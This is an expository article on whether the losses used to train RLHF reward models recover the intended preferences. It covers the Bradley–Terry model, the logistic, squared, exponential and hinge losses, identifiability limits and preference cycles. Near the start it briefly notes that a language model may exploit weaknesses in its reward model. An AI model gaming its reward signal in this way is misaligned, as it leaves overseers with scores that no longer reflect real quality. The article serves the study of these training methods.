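# Fisher consistency of the losses used to train AI reward models

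## What Fisher consistency means and how reward models are trained

A rule for estimating an unknown quantity from data is Fisher consistent if it returns the true value when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1922) stated the idea in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* for quantities such as a standard deviation. Statisticians later extended it to losses, the functions that engineers minimise when they train a machine learning system. One such system is the reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human judgements and whose scores they then use to guide the training of a large language model. Whether the scores are suitable for this depends partly on what the reward model would learn from unlimited judgements.

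### From human labels to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The label records only this preference. Developers collect these labels because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

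The reward model itself begins as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and attach a small linear layer that turns the network's internal summary of a prompt and response into a single number, the score. (In the 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA model, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers.) For each labelled pair the network scores the chosen response and the rejected response, and the training loss is

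−log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This logistic loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the other, about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and roughly equal to the gap between the scores when the rejected response scores far higher. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

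Once the reward model is trained, its scores replace the rater's judgments. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving. Best-of-N sampling takes fewer resources and leaves the language model unchanged. Developers draw N responses and keep the highest-scoring one.

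For a safety classifier, raters label one text at a time as harmful or harmless. Developers can again put a one-number output on a language model, read σ(score) as the probability p that the text is harmful, and minimise −log p on harmful examples and −log(1 − p) on harmless ones. Lambert describes the same recipe for models that judge whether a solution to a problem is correct. A safety classifier's score is used to make a decision, such as whether to block a response, so someone has to choose a threshold. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that if a missed positive is given weight 1 − α and a false alarm weight α, the best rule flags a case when its probability of being positive exceeds α. A developer who thinks missing a harmful text is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one should therefore block any text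 with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The σ in the reward model's loss comes from an assumption about how people choose. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 that each item being compared has a positive strength, and that item i beats item j with probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If an item's score is the logarithm of its strength, that probability is σ(score of i − score of j).

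The preference probability η is the chance that a rater drawn from the labelling process prefers the first of two given responses to the second for a given prompt. Its log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), are zero when η is 1/2 and positive when the rater is more likely than not to pick the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of every preference equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

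Suppose responses A, B and C to some prompt have scores 2.2, 1.1 and 0. The difference between A and B is 1.1, which corresponds to odds of about three to one, so raters prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time. They prefer B to C equally often. Under the model, these two probabilities determine the third. The odds for A over C must be three times three, or nine to one, so raters prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. Adding 5 to all three scores changes none of these predictions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

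The comparison distribution describes how often raters see each prompt and pair of responses, regardless of how they answer. Suppose 80 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, 15 per cent between B and C, and 5 per cent between A and C. A scorer with the right order, A then B then C, agrees with 75.75 per cent of the labels, and no scorer can do better because raters vary in their answers. Swapping B and C lowers agreement to 68.25 per cent, while swapping A and B lowers it to 35.75 per cent. Raters are equally sure about both pairs, so the second swap lowers agreement more only because A and B are compared more than five times as often as B and C.

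### Fisher's criterion

A statistic satisfies Fisher's criterion, which he called a matter of common sense, if, "calculated from the whole population, it is equal to the required parameter". Savage (1976) put this in modern terms. An estimator is a functional T, a rule that takes in a probability distribution and returns a number. It is Fisher consistent for a parameter θ if, for every distribution in the family under study, T returns that distribution's value of θ. To get an estimate from data, the statistician applies T to the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observed points weight 1/n.

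The sample mean is the simplest case, where T takes the expected value of a distribution. For the empirical distribution of three heights, 160, 170 and 180 centimetres, T returns their average, 170 centimetres. For a population with mean μ, T returns μ, so the sample mean is Fisher consistent for μ.

Consistency is a modest requirement. Fisher pointed out that two different formulas give the correct standard deviation for a normal population, one based on the average absolute deviation from the mean and the other on the average squared deviation. Both are consistent, but the absolute-deviation formula needs 14 per cent more observations to reach the same accuracy. He introduced a further criterion, efficiency, to choose between them.

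Fisher consistency is easy to confuse with unbiasedness, which concerns the average of an estimate over repeated samples of a fixed size. Take numbers spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, and estimate θ by the largest number in the sample. The largest value in the population is θ, so the estimator is Fisher consistent. But the largest of n observations always falls short, on average by a factor of n/(n + 1), which for nine observations means an estimate 10 per cent too low. (The familiar variance estimate that divides by n − 1 is unbiased but depends on n as well as on the empirical distribution, so strictly it falls outside Fisher's definition.)

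Most statisticians now call an estimator consistent if its values converge to the truth as the sample size n grows, which differs from Fisher's definition. Savage found that Fisher treated the two definitions as interchangeable for some time but ultimately rejected the one based on convergence, because he came to feel that limits give too little control over practice. For example, an estimator that returns zero for every sample smaller than 10^1000 and behaves sensibly for larger ones does converge, but nobody could ever use it.

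Fisher's definition can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting an estimator that doesn't approach the true value as data accumulate. Suppose T returns the mean of any continuous distribution and zero for any discrete one. T is Fisher consistent for the mean of a normal population, but an empirical distribution is always discrete, so the estimate is zero at every sample size. Such cases are unusual. The empirical distribution approaches the population distribution as the sample grows, so if a Fisher consistent T varies smoothly from one distribution to the next, the estimate approaches the true value.

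### From parameters to losses

Training by minimising a loss fits Fisher's scheme, with T as the functional that maps a distribution to the function with the lowest expected loss under it. T describes ideal training on the available data when applied to the empirical distribution, and gives the population minimiser when applied to the true distribution. Defining the correct function also requires choosing a target loss, which is the error one ultimately cares about.

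An obvious target loss for a reward model is the misranking loss, which is 1 if the response the rater rejected has the higher score, 0 if the chosen one does, and 1/2 for a tie. Nobody trains on it directly, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at a tie, where the loss jumps, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move the weights. Suppose a rater chose B, but the network gives A a score of 1.3 and B a score of 1.0. The misranking loss is 1, and it is still 1 if A's score drops to 1.2. The logistic loss falls from 0.85 to 0.80 with the same change, so gradient descent can use it. Methods that avoid gradients face a different obstacle. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that for many interesting classes of functions, minimising the average 0–1 error on a sample is computationally intractable. A convex surrogate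 loss, such as the logistic loss, makes the problem tractable when the predictor is linear in its parameters. With a deep network the problem is not convex even with a convex surrogate, but the surrogate still gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

The usual defence of surrogates was that they lie above the 0–1 loss, so minimising a surrogate lowers an upper bound on the error. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (published in a journal as Lin 2004), objected that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the error itself, especially when the bound is loose. Lin instead used Fisher's idea of consistency. The best possible two-class classifier picks the likelier label for every input, so Lin called a loss Fisher consistent if its population minimiser has the same sign as p(x) − 1/2, where p(x) is the probability of the positive label.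 Let V(z) be the loss at margin z, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Two mild conditions are together enough for Fisher consistency: V(z) is smaller than V(−z) for every positive z, and V has a nonzero slope at zero. A slightly weaker condition also admits losses that heavily penalise predictions for being too confidently correct.

Bartlett and colleagues built on Tong Zhang's 2004 work to turn this yes-or-no property into a quantitative one. For each input where one label is more likely than the other, they require a prediction with the wrong sign to have a strictly higher expected surrogate loss than the best prediction. This condition, called "classification calibration," holds exactly when an expected surrogate loss close to its minimum guarantees a classification error close to its minimum.

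In general, a surrogate loss is Fisher consistent for a target loss if, for every data distribution, every minimiser of the expected surrogate also minimises the expected target loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to preference data. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model. The paper shows that every population minimiser of the logistic loss also maximises the share of labels predicted correctly, and that a model's share falls short of the maximum by at most √2 times the square root of its excess logistic loss. This guarantee is numerically weak. An excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point requires an excess of no more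 than 0.00005.

The result also covers arbitrary functions of a prompt and two responses, a much larger set than the score differences a reward model can express. Bartlett and colleagues identify three sources of error in a trained classifier: the finite sample, the limited class of functions, and the use of a surrogate in place of the target loss. Fisher consistency in this sense addresses only the third.

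### What "preferences" can mean

People who train reward models commonly say that the model learns human preferences. The word covers at least four targets:

1. the order of two responses, meaning which one raters would pick more often;
2. the preference probability, meaning how often they would pick it;
3. one rater's underlying utility, meaning how much better that person finds it;
4. a value function for a population, meaning how good a response is for everyone concerned, under some rule for combining their interests.

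A loss can be consistent for the order of responses without recovering preference probabilities. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that misranking error stays the same under every strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Doubling the scores of A, B and C, for example, preserves their order but raises the predicted preference for A over B from 75 to 90 per cent. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has this limitation in classification, where its population minimiser identifies the more likely label but not its probability. A proper loss, such as the logistic loss, whose population minimiser is the log-odds, also recovers the probability. According to *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (2020), a loss that recovers probabilities also recovers the best decision, but the reverse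 is not always true.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Doubling every score doesn't change which response best-of-N sampling picks. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as halving the penalty τ, so the language model drifts further from its starting point. Stretching the scores unevenly is worse, because it changes which gains in score are worth a given amount of drift. Even a nearly perfect order doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that no function of the pairwise error limits that loss across all problems. If a response rarely appears in comparisons, a reward model can score it very wrongly with little effect on average error, and the language model may later learn to produce that response.

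Converting a choice probability into a utility difference requires an assumption about why choices vary. Under the Bradley–Terry model's assumption, preferences of 75 and 90 per cent correspond to utility differences in the ratio 1 to 2. If the variation in a rater's judgement followed a normal distribution instead, the ratio would be 1 to 1.9. A figure of 75 per cent could also come from either one person who wavers or a pool in which three people in four always choose A and the fourth never does. In the pool, the utility difference inferred from that figure doesn't describe any individual. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each user's comparisons.

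A value function for a population requires still more. Suppose four people each choose the response that is better for them. Response A is better than B by one unit for three of them and worse by five units for the fourth. Three quarters of the labels favour A, but the sum of the units favours B. If the fourth person lost only one unit with A, the sum would favour A, but the distribution of labels would be the same. No loss computed from those labels can therefore be Fisher consistent for the sum, however many labels the developer collects.

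## Raters who share one reward function

The four people in the last example disagreed because they wanted different things. Now suppose that all raters share one reward function r, and that every label follows the Bradley–Terry model with r as the score. Labels still conflict, but only by chance. If one response is better by 1.1 units of reward, a quarter of the labels favour the other one. Suppose also that labels are unlimited and that the reward model can represent any score function. Then only the loss and the choice of pairs shown to raters affect what the model learns.

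### The logistic loss on one pair

Consider one prompt and two responses, and let u be the first response's score minus the second's. With probability η the rater picks the first response, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−u)). Otherwise the rater picks the second, and the loss is log(1 + e^u). The expected loss is therefore

η log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^u).

As u rises, the first logarithm changes at the rate −(1 − σ(u)) and the second at the rate σ(u). Weighting these rates by η and 1 − η gives the derivative of the expected loss:

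−η(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − η)σ(u) = σ(u) − η.

Here σ(u) is the model's predicted probability that the rater picks the first response. As u increases, the expected loss falls while σ(u) is below η and rises once σ(u) is above it. The minimum is therefore where σ(u) = η, which means that u equals the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)). It is the only minimum because the second derivative, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is positive for every u.

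When η is 0.75, the expected loss is 0.693 if the scores are equal, 0.562 if they differ by 1.10, and 0.655 if they differ by 2.20. A score difference twice as large as it should be is therefore almost as bad as no difference. Wills and colleagues also cover the case in which raters always agree, so η is 1. The loss then keeps falling as u grows, and no finite difference minimises it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, finite rewards never make η exactly 1, but a handful of labels can easily be unanimous even when η is below 1.

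### From pairs to scores

The training loss averages over many pairs, and a reward model can't choose u separately for each one, because every u is a difference between two scores. The responses A, B and C from the earlier example have rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. The best differences are 1.1 for A over B, 1.1 for B over C and 2.2 for A over C, and the first two add up to the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model they always add up in this way, for any number of responses, so r minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. Each pair has only one minimum, so any other minimiser must agree with r on the difference for every pair that raters compare. (For other preferences the log-odds may not add up, and Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch with a quantity called triangle-curl.)

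Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write the same result in a form that shows the role of the comparison distribution. They prove that

training loss = C + Z × average KL divergence from true to fitted preference probabilities.

The KL divergence measures how badly a fitted probability q describes a true probability η. For a choice between two responses, it is η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)), which is zero when q = η and positive otherwise. The constant C is the loss that remains because raters are unpredictable, and no choice of scores can change it. Z is the share of comparisons that involve two different responses, so it is 1 unless some comparisons pair a response with itself. The average runs over the comparison distribution.

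Suppose again that 80 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, 15 per cent between B and C, and 5 per cent between A and C. The lowest possible expected loss is then 0.550, and the true rewards achieve it. A model that gets the gap between A and B right but scores B and C equally has a loss 0.023 higher. A model that gets the gap between B and C right but scores A and B equally has a loss 0.108 higher. This increase is more than four times as large because raters compare A and B much more often than B and C.

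The comparison distribution thus determines how much each pair's error adds to the loss, but here it doesn't affect where the minimum lies, because one set of scores fits every pair and makes all the KL terms zero, whatever their weights. With unlimited labels, the reward model would learn the same score differences even if a developer showed raters far more pairs of B and C. If no set of scores fit every pair, the weights would determine which pairs the model fits well and which it fits badly.

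Developers can build preference data that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even though human raters may never do so. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds whenever, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a "good" generator writes response X 30 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent of the time, while a "bad" generator writes X 10 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent. X is chosen over Y with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and Y is chosen over X with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. X therefore wins 75 per cent of the comparisons between them, and its score is log 3, or 1.10, higher than Y's. A reward model that recovers these scores perfectly has learned how the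 two generators differ, which may not be what anyone values.

### From excess loss to ranking errors

The log-odds are positive exactly when η is above 1/2, so a model that recovers them also ranks every compared pair correctly. The logistic loss is therefore Fisher consistent for preference accuracy, the share of labels that the model predicts correctly. Training rarely reaches the minimum of the loss, but Wills and colleagues give a square-root bound, which they present as a standard result, that covers models that fall short of it.

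Take one pair and let q = σ(u) be the fitted probability. By the decomposition above, the excess loss on this pair is the KL divergence from η to q. Pinsker's inequality, a general result about probability distributions, limits how far apart η and q can be for a given divergence:

|η − q| ≤ √(KL/2).

A wrong ranking lowers accuracy on the pair by |2η − 1|, for example from 75 to 25 per cent. This drop is twice the distance from η to 1/2. The ranking is wrong only if q lies on the other side of 1/2 from η, so η is at least as far from q as from 1/2. The shortfall on the pair is therefore at most 2|η − q|, which is at most √2 × √KL. The last step averages over pairs and uses Jensen's inequality, by which an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

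The model's accuracy can fall short by close to the 20 percentage points that the bound allows for an excess loss of 0.02. If raters prefer one response 60 per cent of the time in every pair, and the model scores the two responses almost equally but puts the wrong one slightly ahead, it predicts 40 per cent of labels correctly instead of 60. Its excess loss is only 0.0201. A theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives the best possible bound of this kind for any loss. For the logistic loss with an excess of 0.02, it allows 19.9 points instead of 20.

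The bound is much tighter when raters are nearly split on only a few pairs, as Bartlett and colleagues also show. If raters favour one response at least 75 per cent of the time in every pair, each wrong ranking adds at least 0.131 to the excess loss on its pair. An excess loss of 0.02 then means that at most 15 per cent of comparisons are ranked wrongly, and the shortfall in accuracy is at most 7.6 points. Large shortfalls therefore come from pairs on which raters are nearly split, where a wrong ranking also matters least.

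Accuracy has a narrower meaning for a language model trained directly on preferences. Wills and colleagues point out that a pair then counts as correct if training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Both responses may have become less likely, and the preferred one may still be the less likely of the two.

### What the labels leave open

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their labels determine only the differences in score between those responses. A different constant could be added to all the scores for each prompt without changing these differences. The labels therefore can't determine whether a good answer to an easy question deserves a higher score than a fair answer to a hard one.

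Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt often has no effect. Best-of-N sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, so it picks the same response either way. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight τ, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/τ), and the constant cancels out. The constants do matter when scores are compared across prompts, for instance to keep only training examples that score above a fixed threshold.

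The same problem can arise within a single prompt. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe comparisons as a graph, with a line between any two items that have been compared. The scores are determined up to one common constant if the graph is connected, meaning that a path leads from every item to every other. A ranking of tennis players across eras can depend on long paths, because today's players never played most past champions but are linked to them through opponents whose careers overlapped.

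Ten responses form 45 pairs, but under the Bradley–Terry model, nine score differences determine all 45 preference probabilities. With unlimited labels, raters would need to compare only nine of the pairs, as long as those nine link all ten responses.

Suppose a prompt has two short responses and two long ones, and raters only compare short with short and long with long. The labels determine which response in each pair is better and by how much. But the reward model could score both long responses far above both short ones, or far below, with the same loss. Best-of-N sampling would pick a long response every time in the first case and never in the second. In a trained network, the gap between the two groups comes from the architecture and training procedure, because the labels contain no information about it. Labels comparing one short response with one long response would be enough to determine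 it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for language models trained directly on preferences. Raters see only two of three possible responses, so their labels determine only the ratio between the probabilities of those two. If that ratio is 3 to 1, a language model minimises the loss by producing the two responses 75 and 25 per cent of the time, but also by producing them 30 and 10 per cent of the time and the third response the remaining 60 per cent. The example uses a squared loss, but the logistic loss also leaves the third response's probability undetermined.

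### Other losses on one pair

Several methods for training language models on preferences replace the logistic loss with another function of u, which is now the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, match these methods to losses that statisticians have long used for classification. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the logistic loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses the squared loss, (1 − u)². SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u). Tang and colleagues found no existing method that used the exponential loss, e^(−u), which is best known from the AdaBoost algorithm. They also prove that training a language model directly with any of these losses has the same ideal result as fitting a reward model with that loss and then maximising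 its scores under the usual penalty, so what holds for the scores also holds for the language model.

The method used for the logistic loss also gives the best difference for the other losses. For the exponential loss, the derivative −ηe^(−u) + (1 − η)e^u is zero at half the log-odds. For the squared loss, the derivative −2η(1 − u) + 2(1 − η)(1 + u) is zero at 2η − 1. The expected hinge loss is a straight line with slope 1 − 2η between −1 and 1 and rises beyond either end, so its minimum is at 1 if raters favour the first response and at −1 if they favour the second.

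| Loss | Minimising difference | At η = 0.51 | At η = 0.75 | At η = 0.99 | What the difference reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.04 | 1.10 | 4.60 | Probability |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.02 | 0.55 | 2.30 | Probability |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Probability |
| Hinge | 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Order only |

For every loss here except the hinge, one can recover the preference probability from the reward difference u, but the formula depends on the loss. It is σ(u) for the logistic loss, σ(2u) for the exponential loss and (1 + u)/2 for the squared loss. If the squared loss gives a difference of 0.5, the correct probability is 75 per cent, but applying σ would give about 62 per cent.

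All four losses give the right order on a single pair. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss does so for every η if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. A developer can easily break this condition by accident, for example by starting from the exponential loss and, to discourage mistakes, using e^(−2u) whenever the model ranks a pair wrongly. The new loss is still convex and still falls as u rises, but it has a kink at zero. For any preference between one third and two thirds, a reward difference of zero now minimises the expected loss. If raters prefer a response 60 per cent of the time, the model that minimises this loss gives both responses the same reward.

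### When the differences must come from scores

These results assume the model can choose u freely for each pair. But a reward model must compute every difference from one set of scores, and this constraint causes problems for some losses even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Under the squared loss, the best score difference is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 for A over B and for B over C, and 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 for A over C, which raters prefer 90 per cent of the time. No scores can satisfy all three, because two adjacent gaps of 0.5 put A 1.0 above C. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the loss is smallest when the adjacent gaps are 0.433 and the gap between A and C is 0.867. These gaps correspond to preference probabilities of 71.7 and 93.3 per cent, where the true figures are 75 and 90. The squared loss is therefore misspecified here, even though the raters have a single reward function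 and the network can represent it.

The compromise also depends on the comparison distribution. With the 80, 15 and 5 per cent shares used earlier, the gap between A and B becomes 0.491 and the gap between B and C becomes 0.452, as if the first improvement were worth more than the second, although the rewards haven't changed. The logistic loss would give 1.10 for both gaps under either distribution.

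In some designs the squared loss even gets the order wrong. For example, we can add a fourth response, D, with a reward of 3.3, and have raters compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D. They prefer D to C 96.4 per cent of the time, so the squared loss puts D 0.93 above C. It puts A 1.0 above C, by adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. A therefore scores higher than D, even though raters would choose D over A three times out of four. This happens because the squared loss fits each compared pair's gap to 2η − 1, which can never exceed 1, so the two moderate gaps add up to more than the single large gap between D and C.

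This can't happen if both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that score differences under the IPO loss are then proportional to differences in average win rate, the probability that a response beats another drawn from that distribution. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward always has a higher average win rate, so the scores rank responses in the same order as the reward, though the gaps between them differ. The proof makes no assumption about where preferences come from, and its authors intended to target the average win rate, so IPO is misspecified only if the aim is to recover the reward. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov note in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025) that the squared loss would recover a reward if the probability of preferring one response to another were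 1/2 plus half the reward gap. Raters who preferred A to B 75 per cent of the time, and B to C 75 per cent of the time, would then always choose A over C.

The hinge loss can fail to rank responses correctly even with independent draws. Suppose that 10 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, 30 per cent between B and C, and 60 per cent between A and C. The minimiser scores both A and B exactly 1 above C, so they tie. Raising A's score by a small amount would reduce the loss on pairs of A and B by 0.05 times that amount, but add 0.06 times that amount on pairs of A and C. Lowering B's score would increase the total loss even more. Tang and colleagues limit their guarantee of correct order to models that take both responses as input together, and they only conjecture that some of their results carry over to scores in practice. The limit matters because, in this example, the Bradley–Terry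 model holds exactly and A still scores no higher than B, although A is better.

The score differences that minimise a loss must add up whenever reward gaps do, so the best difference for A over C must equal the best difference for A over B plus the best difference for B over C. Only constant multiples of the log-odds have this property for every set of rewards. The exponential loss therefore works when the model scores each response, but it recovers r/2 instead of r, and a developer who switched to it without adjusting τ would in effect double the penalty. A squared error also works if it measures the error in the predicted probability. One example is the Savage loss, (1 − σ(u))², which Tang and colleagues list among the untried options and whose minimiser is the log-odds. However, it is nearly flat when the model is confidently wrong, so gradient descent does little to correct the worst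 mistakes.

Experiments don't show the advantage for the logistic loss that this analysis might suggest. Tang and colleagues trained language models to summarise text with each of these losses and found similar performance after tuning the strength of the penalty. In a small summarisation study, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than the logistic, which they attribute to its stronger curvature. Neither experiment tests whether the scores recover a shared reward, and real raters may not have one. There is also a mathematical reason to expect similar performance. Tang and colleagues show that every smooth loss in their family behaves like a rescaled squared loss when score differences are near zero. At a preference of 55 per cent, the best score differences are 0.201 for the logistic loss and 0.100 for the squared, a ratio of almost exactly two to one, which a change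 in τ can offset. At 99 per cent the ratio is nearly five to one. The choice of loss should therefore matter most for data in which raters strongly agree.

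## Preferences that no single score can reproduce

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss is still Fisher consistent for preference accuracy, because the theorem of Wills and colleagues holds whatever the raters prefer. Yet a reward model that minimises this loss, even with unlimited labels and a network of unlimited size, can rank the response that beats all others second, which seems to contradict the consistency result.

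Both facts hold because the theorem covers predictors that can give every pair its own log-odds, whereas a reward model can only use differences between scores. The differences for two pairs can determine the difference for a third, and the raters' preferences may not match it.

### Why the differences must cancel

Write s_A for the score of response A. Around any three responses, a reward model's predicted log-odds add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

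(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

A reward model can therefore match the raters exactly only if the raters' own log-odds also sum to zero around every three responses. Wills and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. If the sum is always zero, one can pick any response as a reference and score each response by its log-odds against that reference. The difference between any two scores then equals the raters' log-odds between those two responses.

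Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds are log 2 for each pair, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and no scores can reproduce them. Three raters who disagree can produce this cycle even if each has a consistent ranking, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same cycle as an example.

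If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50 per cent for every pair, and its loss is 0.6931 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A predictor with separately adjustable log-odds for each pair would predict two thirds and reach a loss of 0.6365 nats. Collecting more labels does not remove this difference of about 0.057 nats per compared pair.

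Equal scores predict 50 per cent of labels correctly if a tie counts as half right. Scores that rank the responses A, B, C do better, at 56 per cent, because they match the majority preference on two of the three pairs. A predictor that can pick a winner for each pair separately gets 67 per cent.

The tie also depends on how often raters see each pair. With the earlier shares of 80 per cent for A and B, 15 per cent for B and C, and 5 per cent for A and C, the minimiser scores A 0.60 above B and B 0.19 above C. It predicts that raters choose A over C 69 per cent of the time, but they actually choose C 67 per cent of the time. Rotating these shares among the pairs would give B or C the highest score instead. The comparison distribution had no effect on what the logistic loss recovered under the Bradley–Terry model, but here it determines which response scores highest.

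### The win totals that training matches

A simple condition describes the minimiser for any preferences. Let w_ij be the share of comparisons that are between responses i and j, and η_ij the probability that raters prefer i. On a single pair, the expected loss changes with the score difference at the rate σ(s_i − s_j) − η_ij. Raising the score of i changes all of its differences at once, so the total rate is the sum of these terms over its opponents, each weighted by w_ij. At the minimum this sum is zero for every response:

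Σ_j w_ij σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij η_ij.

The left side is the predicted share of comparisons that i wins, and the right side is the actual share. Training therefore makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, though the prediction for every individual pair may be wrong. In the cycle with equal shares, each response wins half of its comparisons, which is also the share predicted by equal scores.

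When raters compare all pairs equally often, the condition also means that the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual win totals. A response with a higher score has a higher fitted probability of beating every common opponent, and a fitted probability above one half of beating the lower-scoring response. Its fitted win total is therefore higher, and so is its actual win total, because fitted and actual totals agree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* and link it to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by average win rate. They add a small penalty on large scores so that the loss has a minimum even when some preferences are unanimous.

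The same argument works if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution, with the average win rate taken over that distribution. It fails for other designs, such as the cycle in which the three pairs make up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the comparisons. There, C wins 42 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 39 per cent, but the minimiser gives B a higher score than C.

### A majority favourite that comes second

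The order can be wrong even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that B and C are two versions of one answer, and that C contains a mistake which raters notice only when they see the two side by side. Answer A takes a different approach. Raters choose A over B 55 per cent of the time, A over C also 55 per cent, and B over C 95 per cent. The majority order is therefore A, B, C.

With equal shares, the average win rates are 55 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 25 per cent for C. The minimiser therefore ranks B first. It puts B 0.44 above A and A 0.89 above C, which gives these fitted probabilities:

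| Pair | Raters | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

A's two figures add up to 110 in both columns, as the condition on win totals requires, but the model scores B above A even though most labels for that pair favour A. It predicts 65.0 per cent of labels correctly, while any scores in the order A, B, C would predict 68.3 per cent, the most any predictor could achieve. Best-of-N sampling with this model would return B whenever both A and B were among the candidates.

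Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Here such a function exists, but minimising the logistic loss does not find it, because widening the gap between the scores of B and C lowers the loss more than reversing a nearly even pair raises it.

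B ranks first only because raters also compared its flawed copy. If they had compared only A and B, the reward model would rank A first. A developer whose language model writes many flawed variants of one kind of answer could therefore raise the good version's score above its rivals' without changing anyone's opinion of it. Comparing A and B more often would help, but A would come first only if raters compared that pair more than four times as often as each of the other pairs.

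### How much loss is unavoidable

Wills and colleagues define a measure of misfit called the triangle-curl, I. To compute it, one draws three responses to a prompt independently, adds the raters' log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, then squares the sum and averages over draws and prompts. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits.

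With three responses, when scores are chosen so that their differences fit the log-odds with the least squared error, the error on each pair is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the triangle. In the cycle, that sum is 2.08, so the error on every pair is 0.69. In general, the mean squared error is I/3.

The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so an error in a pair's log-odds raises the loss above its minimum by at most one eighth of the squared error. The unavoidable excess loss is therefore at most I/24. For a limited class of networks, Wills and colleagues add a term for how badly the class approximates the best scores. A larger network can shrink this term but does not change I.

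The lower bound needs stronger assumptions, because the loss becomes almost flat when predictions are near 0 or 1. If both the raters' probabilities and the model's always lie between δ and 1 − δ, the second derivative is at least δ², and the excess loss is at least δ²I/6. Ordinary networks can produce arbitrarily large scores, so Wills and colleagues prove this bound only for networks with scores clipped to a fixed range. Even the upper bound requires finite log-odds, which rules out pairs on which raters are unanimous.

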